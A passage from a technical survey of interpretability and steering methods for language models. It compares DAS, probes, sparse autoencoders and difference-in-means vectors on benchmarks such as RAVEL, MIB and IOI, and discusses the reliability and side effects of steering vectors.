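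On Pythia-6.9B, the largest model tested, DAS scored 9.95, the linear probe 3.42 and difference-in-means 2.91. These scores are logarithms, so 9.95 means that the odds shifted by a factor of about 21,000, compared with 31 for the probe and 18 for difference-in-means. K-means and PCA scored 1.87 and 1.81. Linear discriminant analysis scored only 0.27 even though it uses labels, so a method designed to separate two groups does not necessarily find a direction that changes the model's behavior.

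### Arbitrary answers as a control

DAS may lead partly because it is flexible. It can adjust as many numbers as the activation contains until the model produces the desired word. It might therefore find a direction that makes the model produce that word, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

Arora and colleagues test this with control tasks that replace the two answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". In the pronoun task, for example, the correct answer after "John walked because" becomes "dog" instead of "he", and after "Jane walked because" it becomes "give" instead of "she". The model has no mechanism that leads from a man's name to "dog", so a method that succeeds on the control task is creating a connection instead of finding one. Arora and colleagues define a method's selectivity as its log odds-ratio on the real task minus its log odds-ratio on the control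 task. They compute this difference at each place before choosing the best region.

This correction reverses the order of the methods on the larger models:

| Model | DAS | Linear probe | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

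On Pythia-6.9B, DAS falls from 9.95 to 2.48. It must therefore have averaged at least 7.47 on the arbitrary tasks in the places where it did best on the real ones. DAS even had an effect in an untrained model, as an earlier study had found for a variant of the method.

The reversal is less clear-cut than it looks from these figures, because the control in effect penalizes only DAS. A probe and a difference-in-means vector depend only on how the inputs are grouped, and the groups are the same in both tasks, so each method finds the same direction in both. There is no particular reason for a patch along that direction to raise "dog" over "give". The probe's selectivity on Pythia-6.9B is even higher than its original score, which can only happen if some of its patches moved the model away from the arbitrary answers.

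Subtracting the control score may also penalize DAS too much. To produce "dog" after men's names and "give" after women's, DAS still needs a direction that distinguishes the two kinds of names. The control score depends partly on this real information about the property, so subtracting it removes some of the credit for finding that information. The probe also had a small advantage, because Arora and colleagues report the better of two probes with different settings for models larger than 70 million parameters. The probe's lead over DAS becomes visible at the next size up from 70 million.

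The control does show that a high score from a method trained on outputs is weak evidence by itself. Such a score shows that some direction can control the answer, but not that the model uses this direction when nobody intervenes. A researcher can strengthen the evidence by testing the direction on words that weren't used to train it. Boguraev and colleagues did this by keeping the contexts and changing the answers.

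The choice of method matters less for locating a property, because DAS and the probe largely agreed on the most important regions. The sentence "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" differs from the other input in its pair only in the first word. In Pythia-1B, information about negation moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later layers, where the model uses it to predict "any".

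The model learns this route in stages. After 1,000 training steps, patching has an effect only at the first word and the main verb. It also has an effect at the auxiliary "has" by step 2,000 and at "that" by step 3,000. The development is similar for question words such as "who", which leave a gap later in the sentence, and there the main verb becomes part of the route after step 10,000.

### Changing one property and leaving the others alone

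A log odds-ratio measures whether a patch changes the intended answer, but not what else the patch changes. If a direction encoded both the subject's grammatical number and its identity, patching along it could turn "is" into "are" and also make the model continue as if the sentence were about someone else.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test for such side effects with things that have several known attributes. Paris, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. Their dataset contains 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose that a method claims to have found the feature for a city's continent. A researcher copies this feature from "Tokyo" into two runs about Paris:

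| Base input | Source input | Output if the feature carries only the continent | Score it counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Tokyo is a large city | Asia | Cause |
| People in Paris speak | Tokyo is a large city | French | Isolate |

Write $A$ for the attribute that the feature should carry, $E$ for the entity in the base input and $E'$ for the one in the source input. The two scores are

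$$\text{Cause} = \Pr\big(\text{output} = A_{E'} \mid \text{question about } A\big),$$

$$\text{Isolate} = \Pr\big(\text{output} = A^*_{E} \mid \text{question about another attribute } A^*\big).$$

The second score is averaged over the other attributes, and the final score is the mean of the two.

These inputs are far from minimal pairs, since Paris and Tokyo differ in almost everything the dataset records. The questions about other attributes compensate for this, because if the feature also encodes the language, the model will complete the second base input with "Japanese".

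Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B by patching the last token of each entity's name. One test used new entities and the other used new prompts:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A patch that did nothing would score about 0% for Cause. It would score about 100% for Isolate because Huang and colleagues mostly use prompts that the model answers correctly. Its average would be about 50%, slightly more than the SAE achieved. One reason the SAE scored lower is that it reproduces activations imperfectly, so inserting its version can change answers that should have stayed the same.

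Ordinary DAS is trained only to cause the intended change. Intervening on the features it found for any attribute of a city also tended to change the continent and the time zone. Huang and colleagues added training examples in which the answer should stay the same, which produced the method in the last row. This method separated language from continent, but it could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

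Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score may not be possible. If a model comes to treat Paris as a Japanese city, it could reasonably also give Japanese as the language spoken there. A low Isolate score can therefore mean that a method found too broad a feature, or that the model derives one attribute from another. The score also depends on the layer. For a city's country, the Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, although the Cause score was already fairly high at layer 8.

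Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include this test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures for SAEs. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, mainly on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Huang and colleagues chose an SAE's features with a classifier, which selects whatever predicts the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained a mask to select features that score well on both Cause and Isolate, which gives the SAE a better chance. As an upper reference point, they combined such a mask with DAS and reached 0.87. This method had more trainable parameters and trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

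Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, did best on this test in the usual sparsity range of 20 to 200 features active at once. They were worse than some other types at reconstructing activations, which is what SAE developers have mostly tried to improve. Scores tended to rise when more than 400 features were active. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that stricter sparsity forces several concepts into one feature. If so, the sparsity that makes features easiest to interpret may make them less useful for changing one attribute at a time.

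### Testing a proposed algorithm

Besides facts about the input, such as country and continent, a model may represent intermediate results that appear in neither the input nor the answer, such as the digit it carries in an addition. The part of MIB that tests methods for finding a property in the activations covers both. Mueller and colleagues write a small algorithm that the model might follow, and a method has to find where the model represents one of the algorithm's variables. The score is the percentage of patches after which the model gives the output the algorithm predicts.

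For addition, the base input could be 17 + 25 and the source input 30 + 47. Adding 7 and 5 produces a carried 1, but adding 0 and 7 does not. If a researcher copies only the carried digit from the source, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

In multiple-choice questions, the position of the correct option is easy to confuse with its letter. Suppose the base input lists its options as A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. The source input uses W, X, Y and Z, and the second is correct. If the patched features carry the position, the model should answer "B", the second letter in the base input. If they carry the letter, it should answer "X". The same logic separated a name from its position in IOI.

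Mueller and colleagues compare DAS with masks that select from a fixed set of candidates. The candidates are the single numbers in the activation, its principal components, or the features of an SAE. They train all the masks on the same pairs and for the same score as DAS, so DAS has no advantage in supervision here. Its advantage is that it can choose any directions, whereas a mask can only combine the candidates it receives. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

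| Variable | DAS | Single numbers | Principal components | SAE features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter of the answer (ARC, easy) | 88% | 85% | 84% | 74% | 68% |
| position of the answer (ARC, easy) | 74% | 69% | 72% | 55% | 47% |
| carried digit | 54% | 47% | 37% | 38% | 35% |
| continent of a city | 75% | 68% | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| country of a city | 58% | 53% | 48% | 50% | 47% |

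DAS scores highest in every row, and SAE features do no better than the single activation values that an SAE is supposed to improve on. For the country, SAE features score 50%, the same as a patch with no effect would, because the answer should change in only half of these tests.

Averaging over layers matters for the comparison because a result from one favorable layer does not show that a method can separate two variables. Even copying the whole activation changed the answer's letter correctly 100% of the time in its best layer. Copying works wherever the activation contains little else that affects the answer.

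The methods may have scored low on the carried digit because they missed it, or because the model represents it in a way that no set of directions can capture. Mueller and colleagues also consider it possible that the model never computes a carried digit and adds in some other way. A benchmark based on a proposed algorithm tests the algorithm and the method together, so we can't tell from a failure alone which of them is wrong.

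The IOI experiment tested how well the position of the repeated name can be separated from the name itself in the four heads of GPT-2 small that steer the model away from that name. Each method was scored by its squared error in predicting the logit difference after each patch. Assigning whole heads to the two variables gave errors of 2.45 for the position and 2.82 for the name. DAS lowered these to 2.20 and 2.08, so splitting the information within heads separates the variables more cleanly than assigning each head to one of them. The comparison did not include SAEs.

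### Editing names with supervised and SAE features

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, do test SAEs on IOI in GPT-2 small. They first built a reference for what good features can achieve. They describe each prompt by three properties: the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For every value of a property, they compute a feature

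$$u_{v} = \text{average activation over prompts with value } v \;-\; \text{average over all prompts}.$$

This extends difference-in-means to properties with many values, such as names. To change the answer's name from Mary to Alice in an activation $h$, a researcher subtracts one feature and adds another:

$$h_{\text{edited}} = h - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Alice}}.$$

Makelov and colleagues compared the edited model with a model patched with the full activation from a prompt that contained the new value. When they changed the answer's name or the order of the names, the two models predicted the same word in more than 80% of cases. Changing the repeated name was less informative, because the unedited model's prediction often matched the patched model's too.

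Simple averages work here because the three properties vary independently in the generated prompts. Makelov and colleagues recommend linear regression for datasets with correlated properties.

An SAE has no feature labeled "Mary", so the test must not depend on what its features mean. For each prompt, a program searches for a few features to remove from the base activation and a few to add from the source activation, to bring the result as close as possible to the source activation. The program can choose different features for every prompt, which allows considerable flexibility in how the SAE is used.

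Even so, the SAE features were less effective. Editing up to six features in SAEs trained on IOI prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer's name. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often required editing 32 or more, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly everything the SAE had represented. The web-text SAEs did about as well as SAEs that had random directions and were trained on IOI prompts. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively and warn that better ones are possible.

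Many of the SAE features still had clear meanings. Some, for instance, were active only for particular names, and keeping only the features with clear meanings preserved much of the model's performance. But the features did not divide the information in the way an edit requires. Yes-or-no properties tended to split into many features that had no clear meaning individually.

In one head that copies the answer into the output, SAEs also found features for the answer's name but few for the repeated name. Yet removing the information about either name changed the logit difference by about 0.5. The vectors for the answer's name were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more features for the repeated name. An SAE can apparently miss a property that affects the output because the same activation contains a slightly stronger one.

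### Features that track a property without changing behavior

The models trained on artificial languages allow a stricter test, because the grammar specifies the role of every word. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* reports SAE features that closely match these roles. In the small fragment of English, one feature is active only on adjectives. In prefix arithmetic, where an operator comes before its operands, another feature is active exactly when the expression needs one more part to be complete.

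If the model used the second feature to decide when to stop, changing it should make expressions too long or too short. The researchers fixed the feature at zero and at plus and minus its largest observed size, then let the model complete unfinished expressions. At every setting, the model added the correct number of parts, four for one expression and eight for another. Fixing the adjective feature at ten different values likewise had almost no effect on the proportion of adjectives in the output or on how many sentences were grammatical.

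A probe would have rated both features highly, since they predict the grammar's categories. But the failed interventions do not prove that the model doesn't use the information. Other features may also carry it, and the model could use those when one is wrong, as happens with backup heads in IOI. The models are also tiny, and the results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the SAEs. When SAE reconstructions replaced its activations, the English model produced valid sentences 92% of the time with one method of enforcing sparsity, but only 0.4% of the time with a different way of scaling the numbers.

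The paper proposes adding a term to SAE training that rewards features for affecting the output, and reports that this often produced features with the expected effects. Such a term would make SAEs more like DAS, so the lesson of the "dog" and "give" tasks would apply to SAEs too.

### What sparse autoencoders can find

RAVEL, MIB and the IOI edits start from a property that a researcher has already named. This favors DAS, which needs a named property and labeled pairs to train. An SAE needs neither, so it can find parts of a mechanism that nobody thought to look for.

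Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) make the best case for this use in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, based on agreement pairs. They treat each SAE feature as a separate part of the model and estimate which features affect the choice of verb, using attribution patching and a more accurate variant of it. They keep whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct as an additional part of the model, called an error term, so that imperfect reconstructions do not distort the result.

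On pairs such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", about 100 features accounted for most of the preference for the right verb in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When single numbers from the activations were used instead, accounting for half of the preference took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing only a few features eliminated the preference, while doing the same with single numbers meant removing hundreds or thousands. Human raters also found the Pythia features much easier to interpret than the single numbers.

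Marks and colleagues point out that the comparison is not entirely fair, because each error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a single number. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features don't capture everything the model depends on. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words.

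The features still revealed steps that researchers would not have thought of from the pairs alone. In sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the relative clause begins and ends. These boundary features help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it for the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active from a noun to the end of its phrase and track the noun's number. A researcher who knew about these features could build pairs to test them, but DAS would not have found them unless someone had first proposed that they exist.

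SAEs can also help when two properties always change together in the examples. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize professions from biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Averaging over these examples could not separate profession from gender. The SAE was trained on general text, where the two vary more freely, so it could have separate features for them. A person read descriptions of the features that the classifier relied on and removed those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then worked better on biographies without this correlation. The method replaces the missing pairs with human judgment about what each feature represents, so its success depends on how readable and complete the features are.

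## Deriving and testing steering vectors with pairs

Researchers compute a steering vector once from a set of pairs and then add it to the activations on unpaired inputs, whereas patching along a direction requires a source run for every input. They still need test inputs with two known answers, or some other way to score the output, to check whether adding the vector has the intended effect.

### From pairs to a vector

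The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* applies it to Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's preferences and attitudes. One set tests for a preference for immediate rewards, for example by offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The vector for this preference comes from these steps:

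1. Write the question twice. Add the letter of the immediate reward to one copy and the letter of the delayed reward to the other.
2. Run the model on both copies and save the residual stream at the answer letter, here after layer 13 of 32.
3. Subtract the activation for the delayed reward from the one for the immediate reward.
4. Repeat this for 250 questions and average the differences. The result is the steering vector $v$.
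5. Choose a strength $\lambda$. While the model answers new questions, replace the residual stream $h$ after the same layer with $h + \lambda v$.

With $\lambda = 1$, the shift is as large as the difference between the two sides' averages. A negative $\lambda$ steers the model away from the behavior.

The answer letter is a confound, like "yes" and "no" in BoolQ, unless each letter stands for the immediate reward in half of the pairs. Even with this balance, the letter's effect cancels only in the average over pairs and remains in each pair's difference.

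Activation Addition, an older method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It is quick to try, but the vector includes everything specific to those two words.

Other researchers compute many differences and take their first principal component instead of their mean. The result depends on whether they first subtract the mean from the differences, as principal component analysis normally does. Suppose three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, −1) and (4, 0), whose mean is (4, 0). Subtracting the mean leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so the first component is (0, 1), the direction in which the differences vary. To get (1, 0), the direction they share, researchers can skip the subtraction or reverse the order of a random half of the pairs, so that the shared direction becomes the largest source of variation.

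Even without subtracting the mean first, principal component analysis gives long differences more influence on the first component than they have on the mean, because it squares them. For example, the differences (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 6) give the component (0, 1), which reflects only the third pair. A component also has no natural length, and its sign is arbitrary, so researchers have to choose both before they can steer with it.

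### Whether the differences agree from pair to pair

Averaging the differences produces a vector even if they point in unrelated directions. Researchers can check whether the differences align by computing the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* computed activation differences for 104 models and 150,000 grammaticality pairs. The pairs cover 67 grammatical phenomena in English, 38 in Chinese and 45 in Russian, with 1,000 pairs per phenomenon. For each pair, the study took the activation at a token near the end of each sentence and subtracted the unacceptable sentence's activation from the acceptable one's.

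In English and Chinese, differences for the same phenomenon were much more similar than those for different phenomena. This gap roughly halved when the study grouped phenomena into broader categories, and roughly halved again when it grouped them into whole fields such as syntax and morphology. If the models mainly represented ungrammaticality as one property, unrelated errors should have produced similar differences. A vector derived from one kind of error would therefore probably transfer poorly to others.

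The study also tested whether pairs that are similar in one model are similar in another. For each pair, it listed the 1% of other pairs with the most similar differences in each model, then measured how much two models' lists overlapped. The average overlap was 47% in English, 41% in Chinese and 14% in Russian, compared with about 1% expected by chance. In Chinese, models trained mainly on English formed a separate group from bilingual and multilingual ones, so the overlap seems to depend on how much text in the language the models were trained on.

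Some of the agreement may come from repeated words. One English pair contrasts "Even Sonia had often hidden" with "\*Even Sonia had ever hidden". If many pairs for this phenomenon swap the same two adverbs, their differences will look alike even if the model represents nothing more general. Shared topics are an unlikely explanation, because the study found only a weak correlation between the similarity of differences and the similarity of sentence meanings. That result doesn't rule out repeated words, since sentences with different meanings can still contain the same changed word.

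These pairs also contain errors, so researchers don't usually derive steering vectors from pairs like them. The two-choice questions allow a more direct test of whether agreement matters for steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured how closely each of the 250 differences in a set aligned with their mean. It then tested the vector on 500 new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and used the slope of the logit difference against strength to measure how well the behavior could be steered. Across the 36 sets, those with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite effect.

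The lengths of the vectors show how much the differences disagreed. Write $\delta_k$ for the difference of pair $k$ and $v$ for the mean. The average of the dot products $\delta_k \cdot v$ is $v \cdot v$, the squared length of $v$. If all the differences have the same length, dividing by that length and by the length of $v$ gives

$$\text{average cosine between } \delta_k \text{ and } v = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \delta_k \rVert}.$$

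In the sets that were easiest to steer, a typical pair's difference vector was about twice as long as the mean difference vector, which implies an average cosine of about 0.5 between them. In the hardest sets it was more than four times as long, implying a cosine below 0.25. Lengths varied little within a set, so these estimates should be fairly good. Using a single pair is risky because, even for an easy behavior, its difference vector is only moderately similar to the mean.

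The same ratio indicates how many pairs an average needs. If typical differences are $M$ times as long as the true mean, and their deviations from it are independent, the average of $n$ differences has a cosine with the true mean of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (M^2 - 1)/n}}.$$

For $M = 4$, this gives a cosine of 0.63 with 10 pairs and 0.93 with 100. For $M = 2$, 10 pairs give 0.88. These values fit the study's measurements, in which most vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. However, stability does not guarantee effective steering, since with 250 pairs the average vector was fairly stable even for behaviors it could hardly steer.

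### Why some answers move the wrong way

Steering raised the average preference for the target behavior but lowered it on 29% to 43% of test samples, depending on how the researcher wrote the training pairs. For individual behaviors, this share ranged from 3% to 50%, and at 50% the vector is as likely to discourage the behavior on a given question as to encourage it.

Such failures could occur when the differences point in different directions. Suppose half of the pairs come from one kind of question and give the difference (4, 1), while the other half come from a second kind and give (−2, 1). The mean is then (1, 1). If moving along (−2, 1) encourages the behavior on the second kind of question, adding (1, 1) discourages it there, because the dot product of the two vectors is −2 + 1 = −1. More pairs in the same proportions would not change the mean, so the researcher would need a separate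 vector for each kind of question, or a method that varies the added vector with the activation.

Disagreement can also come from the answer letters, which is a more harmless cause. Each two-choice difference contains a direction for the behavior plus or minus a direction for the answer letter. If the letter strongly affects the activation, the differences will agree poorly even if the behavior has the same direction in all of them. An earlier study by Tan and colleagues attributed much of the variation between samples to a bias of this kind.

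The study on unreliability compared seven ways of writing pairs to find out whether better pairs would help. Some added an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, some added five solved examples, and some left out the answer letter. Vectors for the same behavior from different formats had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly best. Behaviors that were hard to steer with one format tended to be hard to steer with all of them, and the correlation across behaviors was above 0.8 for many pairs of formats.

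*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that the main problem is how the model represents the behavior, and that better training data cannot solve it. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that these seven formats do not solve it. The formats all use the same questions, and the paper tests the vectors on only one model and only in the original question format, which may favor vectors trained on that format.

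The comparison also shows that agreement between differences is a poor guide for choosing between formats, though it can help predict which behaviors are easy to steer with one format. Differences agreed much more closely in formats with an instruction, and for most behaviors 10 pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to the full vector. Yet these vectors steered no better, probably because every pair in a set contrasts the same two instructions. The differences therefore share whatever separates those instructions, whether or not it affects the answers.

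A second predictor is how well the vector separates the two sides. The study projected the positive and negative activations onto the steering vector and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each side. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Higher values went with better steering.

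For behaviors that were hard to steer, linear discriminant analysis found directions that separated the two sides completely. This doesn't by itself show that the model represents the behavior clearly in a direction that the mean difference misses, because the analysis had only 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction can almost always separate two groups, even if their labels are random. Testing the direction on held-out activations would be necessary to tell whether it reflects the behavior.

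### Choosing the layer, the position and the strength

Grammar makes these choices easier, because researchers know which word should change. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) steers subject-verb agreement in six models from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 32B. Half of the 1,200 prompts have a singular subject, such as "The key to the cabinets", and half have a plural one, such as "The keys to the cabinet". The score is the sum of the logits for "are" and "were" minus the sum for "is" and "was".

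Schiffman's method looks for a direction along which the activations vary a lot and that strongly affects the score. For agreement, this direction was close to the difference-in-means direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92. To choose the layer, he computed a direction at every layer, reversed the last-token activation's component along it, and kept the layer where this most strongly inverted the verb preference. The best layers were all near the end of the model.

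The table shows, for four of the models, the probability that a random prompt with a plural subject gets a higher score for plural verbs than a random prompt with a singular subject. A value of 1 means perfect agreement with the subject, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the preference is completely reversed.

| Model | Layer | No change | Direction removed | Direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
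| Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

If removing the direction had erased all information about grammatical number, the models would have scored near 0.5. Their scores probably fell below that because the second noun in each prompt always has the opposite number from the subject. A model that has lost the subject's number but still represents the second noun's will tend to choose the wrong verb. Schiffman also compared steering methods on prompts in which the two nouns' numbers vary independently, which avoids this problem.

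A fixed vector would push every sentence towards the same number and would also affect words that have nothing to do with agreement. For open-ended text, Schiffman therefore adjusts the intervention at every token. If $q$ is the direction, with length 1, and $\mu$ is the mean activation, the new activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h - 2s\,\big[(h - \mu) \cdot q\big]\, q.$$

At $s = 0.5$ this removes the component along $q$, and at $s = 1$ it reverses it. A singular activation therefore moves towards the plural and a plural one towards the singular. The strength $s$ comes from three runs of the model at each token:

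1. Run the model normally and add up the probabilities of "is", "are", "was" and "were". If the total is below a threshold, leave this token alone.
2. Otherwise, record $m_0$, the log of the probability of the plural verbs divided by that of the singular verbs. Run the model again with a small strength $s_0$ and record the new value, $m_1$.
3. Use the change to estimate the strength that would move $m$ just past zero, and generate the token with that strength.

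The estimate assumes that $m$ changes in a straight line:

$$s = \frac{m_{\text{target}} - m_0}{(m_1 - m_0)/s_0}.$$

Suppose $m_0$ is 2, so the model prefers a plural verb, and the target is −0.5. If a strength of 0.1 lowers $m$ to 1.6, $m$ falls by 4 per unit of strength, so the required strength is 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. A full reversal would be stronger than necessary and more likely to disturb other parts of the output.

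With this method, GPT-2 Medium continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Llama wrote "artificial intelligence have", although "have" is not one of the four verbs in the score. This matters because a direction near the output could just raise some of those four verbs over the others. The direction that affects the four logits most directly also failed one of Schiffman's tests, because removing it did not destroy agreement. Both results suggest that his direction represents number more generally.

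Behaviors such as thoroughness have no single word at which to intervene. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) therefore add their vectors at every token. They choose a layer near the middle of the range in which steering reliably works, which was layer 16 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B and layer 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. They limit steering strength to the widest range over which the model still writes normal text.

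### A task that one vector cannot steer

The adjustments for agreement work because every sentence has the same choice between singular and plural. In indirect object identification, the two possible answers are names that change from prompt to prompt. Schiffman tested this with pairs that swap the names' roles, such as those of Mary and John in the sentence about the store.

At the last token, reversing the component along the difference-in-means direction only partly inverted the preference in GPT-2 small, with a score of 0.37. The score stayed above 0.94 in the other five models. Reversing a subspace of 7 to 21 directions brought the score to about 0 in all six. The difference-in-means probably fails because the change from Mary to John in one pair has little in common with the change from Anne to Tom in another, so these changes mostly cancel when averaged.

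Schiffman split the change at the second mention of the giver into two parts, the average difference over all pairs and the difference between the two names in the prompt. Adding both parts reversed the answer in all six models, with scores below 0.03, but neither part did so reliably alone. Part of the vector therefore has to depend on the input. A fixed vector can get a low score even when the model has a simple representation of the task, because that representation may need more than one direction.

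### Effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) define three requirements for a good intervention, one of which is flipping the answer, and train interventions to meet all three together. Their tasks are indirect object identification and conflicts between a prompt and known facts, such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:", where "Berlin" and "Paris" compete.

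They compare two interventions. One adds a trained vector at each chosen place in the model, and the other only multiplies the activation there by a number:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \beta v \qquad \text{or} \qquad \tilde{h} = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha).$$

Multiplying can strengthen, weaken or reverse what an activation already contributes, but it cannot add a new direction. Setting $\beta = 1$ should make the model prefer the right answer, and $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. Let $D^{+}$ and $D^{-}$ be the logit for the right answer minus the logit for the wrong one under these two settings. Effectiveness is then

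$$E = -\,\text{average of}\;\big[\max(0, -D^{+}) + \max(0, D^{-})\big].$$

If $D^{+}$ is 2 and $D^{-}$ is 0.5, the first setting succeeds and the second falls short by 0.5, so $E$ is −0.5. The best possible value is 0, which requires the intervention to work in both directions on every prompt.

Here, an intervention is faithful if it does not change the probabilities of words other than the two answers. Stoehr and colleagues measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-word predictions before and after the intervention. The divergence is zero when the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. This differs from faithfulness in MIB, which measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model.

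This measure also penalizes the intended change. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.6 and "Paris" 0.3, and an ideal intervention swaps these probabilities without changing any others. The divergence is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. Comparing only the probabilities of the other words would measure side effects separately from the intended change.

Minimality is the number of trained values that differ noticeably from zero. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one place per layer and token, the vectors have about 1.46 million values and the multipliers have 912. Multipliers made up about 85% of the interventions with the best trade-offs between effectiveness and minimality. This measure favors multipliers because changing one place counts as one value for a multiplier and up to 1,600 for a vector. Counting places instead would show more fairly which method needs to change fewer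 parts of the model.

On faithfulness and effectiveness together, the two methods did about equally well. In a separate test with one group of settings on the capital task, vectors were more effective:

| Intervention | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| one multiplier per place | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| one vector per place | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
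| multipliers computed from the activation | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

All three did much worse on a new template, even though its prompts had the same number of tokens. Test pairs that only swap the countries would have made the vectors look almost perfect. The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

### Side effects on other behaviors

Ong and colleagues measured how steering changes a whole answer, which faithfulness for a single word does not show. They tested 67 behaviors in three models and derived a difference-in-means vector for each behavior from prompts that express it and prompts that suppress it. The main experiment included only vectors that changed their target behavior in the intended direction, which 47 to 52 of them did, depending on the model.

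For each of these vectors, the model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, with four answers for each combination. The prompts ranged from coding problems to borderline harmful requests, because a change in refusal, for instance, is visible only where the model might refuse. Another language model rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. Ong and colleagues then fitted a line for each prompt and averaged the slopes:

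$$\text{effect of steering } i \text{ on } j = w_i \cdot \text{average slope of the rating of } j \text{ against strength},$$

where $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths that still produced normal text.

Steering one behavior significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs of different behaviors, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single pattern, ranging from short answers to elaborate ones with more initiative and explanation, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects. Length itself explained at most 19% of the measured effects.

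Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, which rules out that any disturbance of the activations makes answers more elaborate. However, random directions are a weak control for the meaning of a vector, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction. A vector from pairs that vary a suspected confound, such as length, would be a stricter control because it would test whether that confound alone produces the same changes.

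Cosine similarity between steering vectors was a weak predictor of their side effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. One reason is that the effects are often asymmetric, while the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs in which both were significant. Similarity to the refusal direction did not predict effects on refusal either, so a vector at right angles to that direction isn't necessarily safe.

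Ong and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how a vector changes the activations a few layers later and then applies a probe for each behavior. It correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged as major side effects. The method may help researchers decide which side effects to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

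### Different vectors with the same effect

Two vectors can point in different directions and still change a behavior equally. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that researchers therefore cannot identify a unique steering vector from a model's behavior. The simplest form of the argument concerns one logit difference $m$ on one prompt, and uses the same approximation as attribution patching:

$$m(h + v) \approx m(h) + g \cdot v,$$

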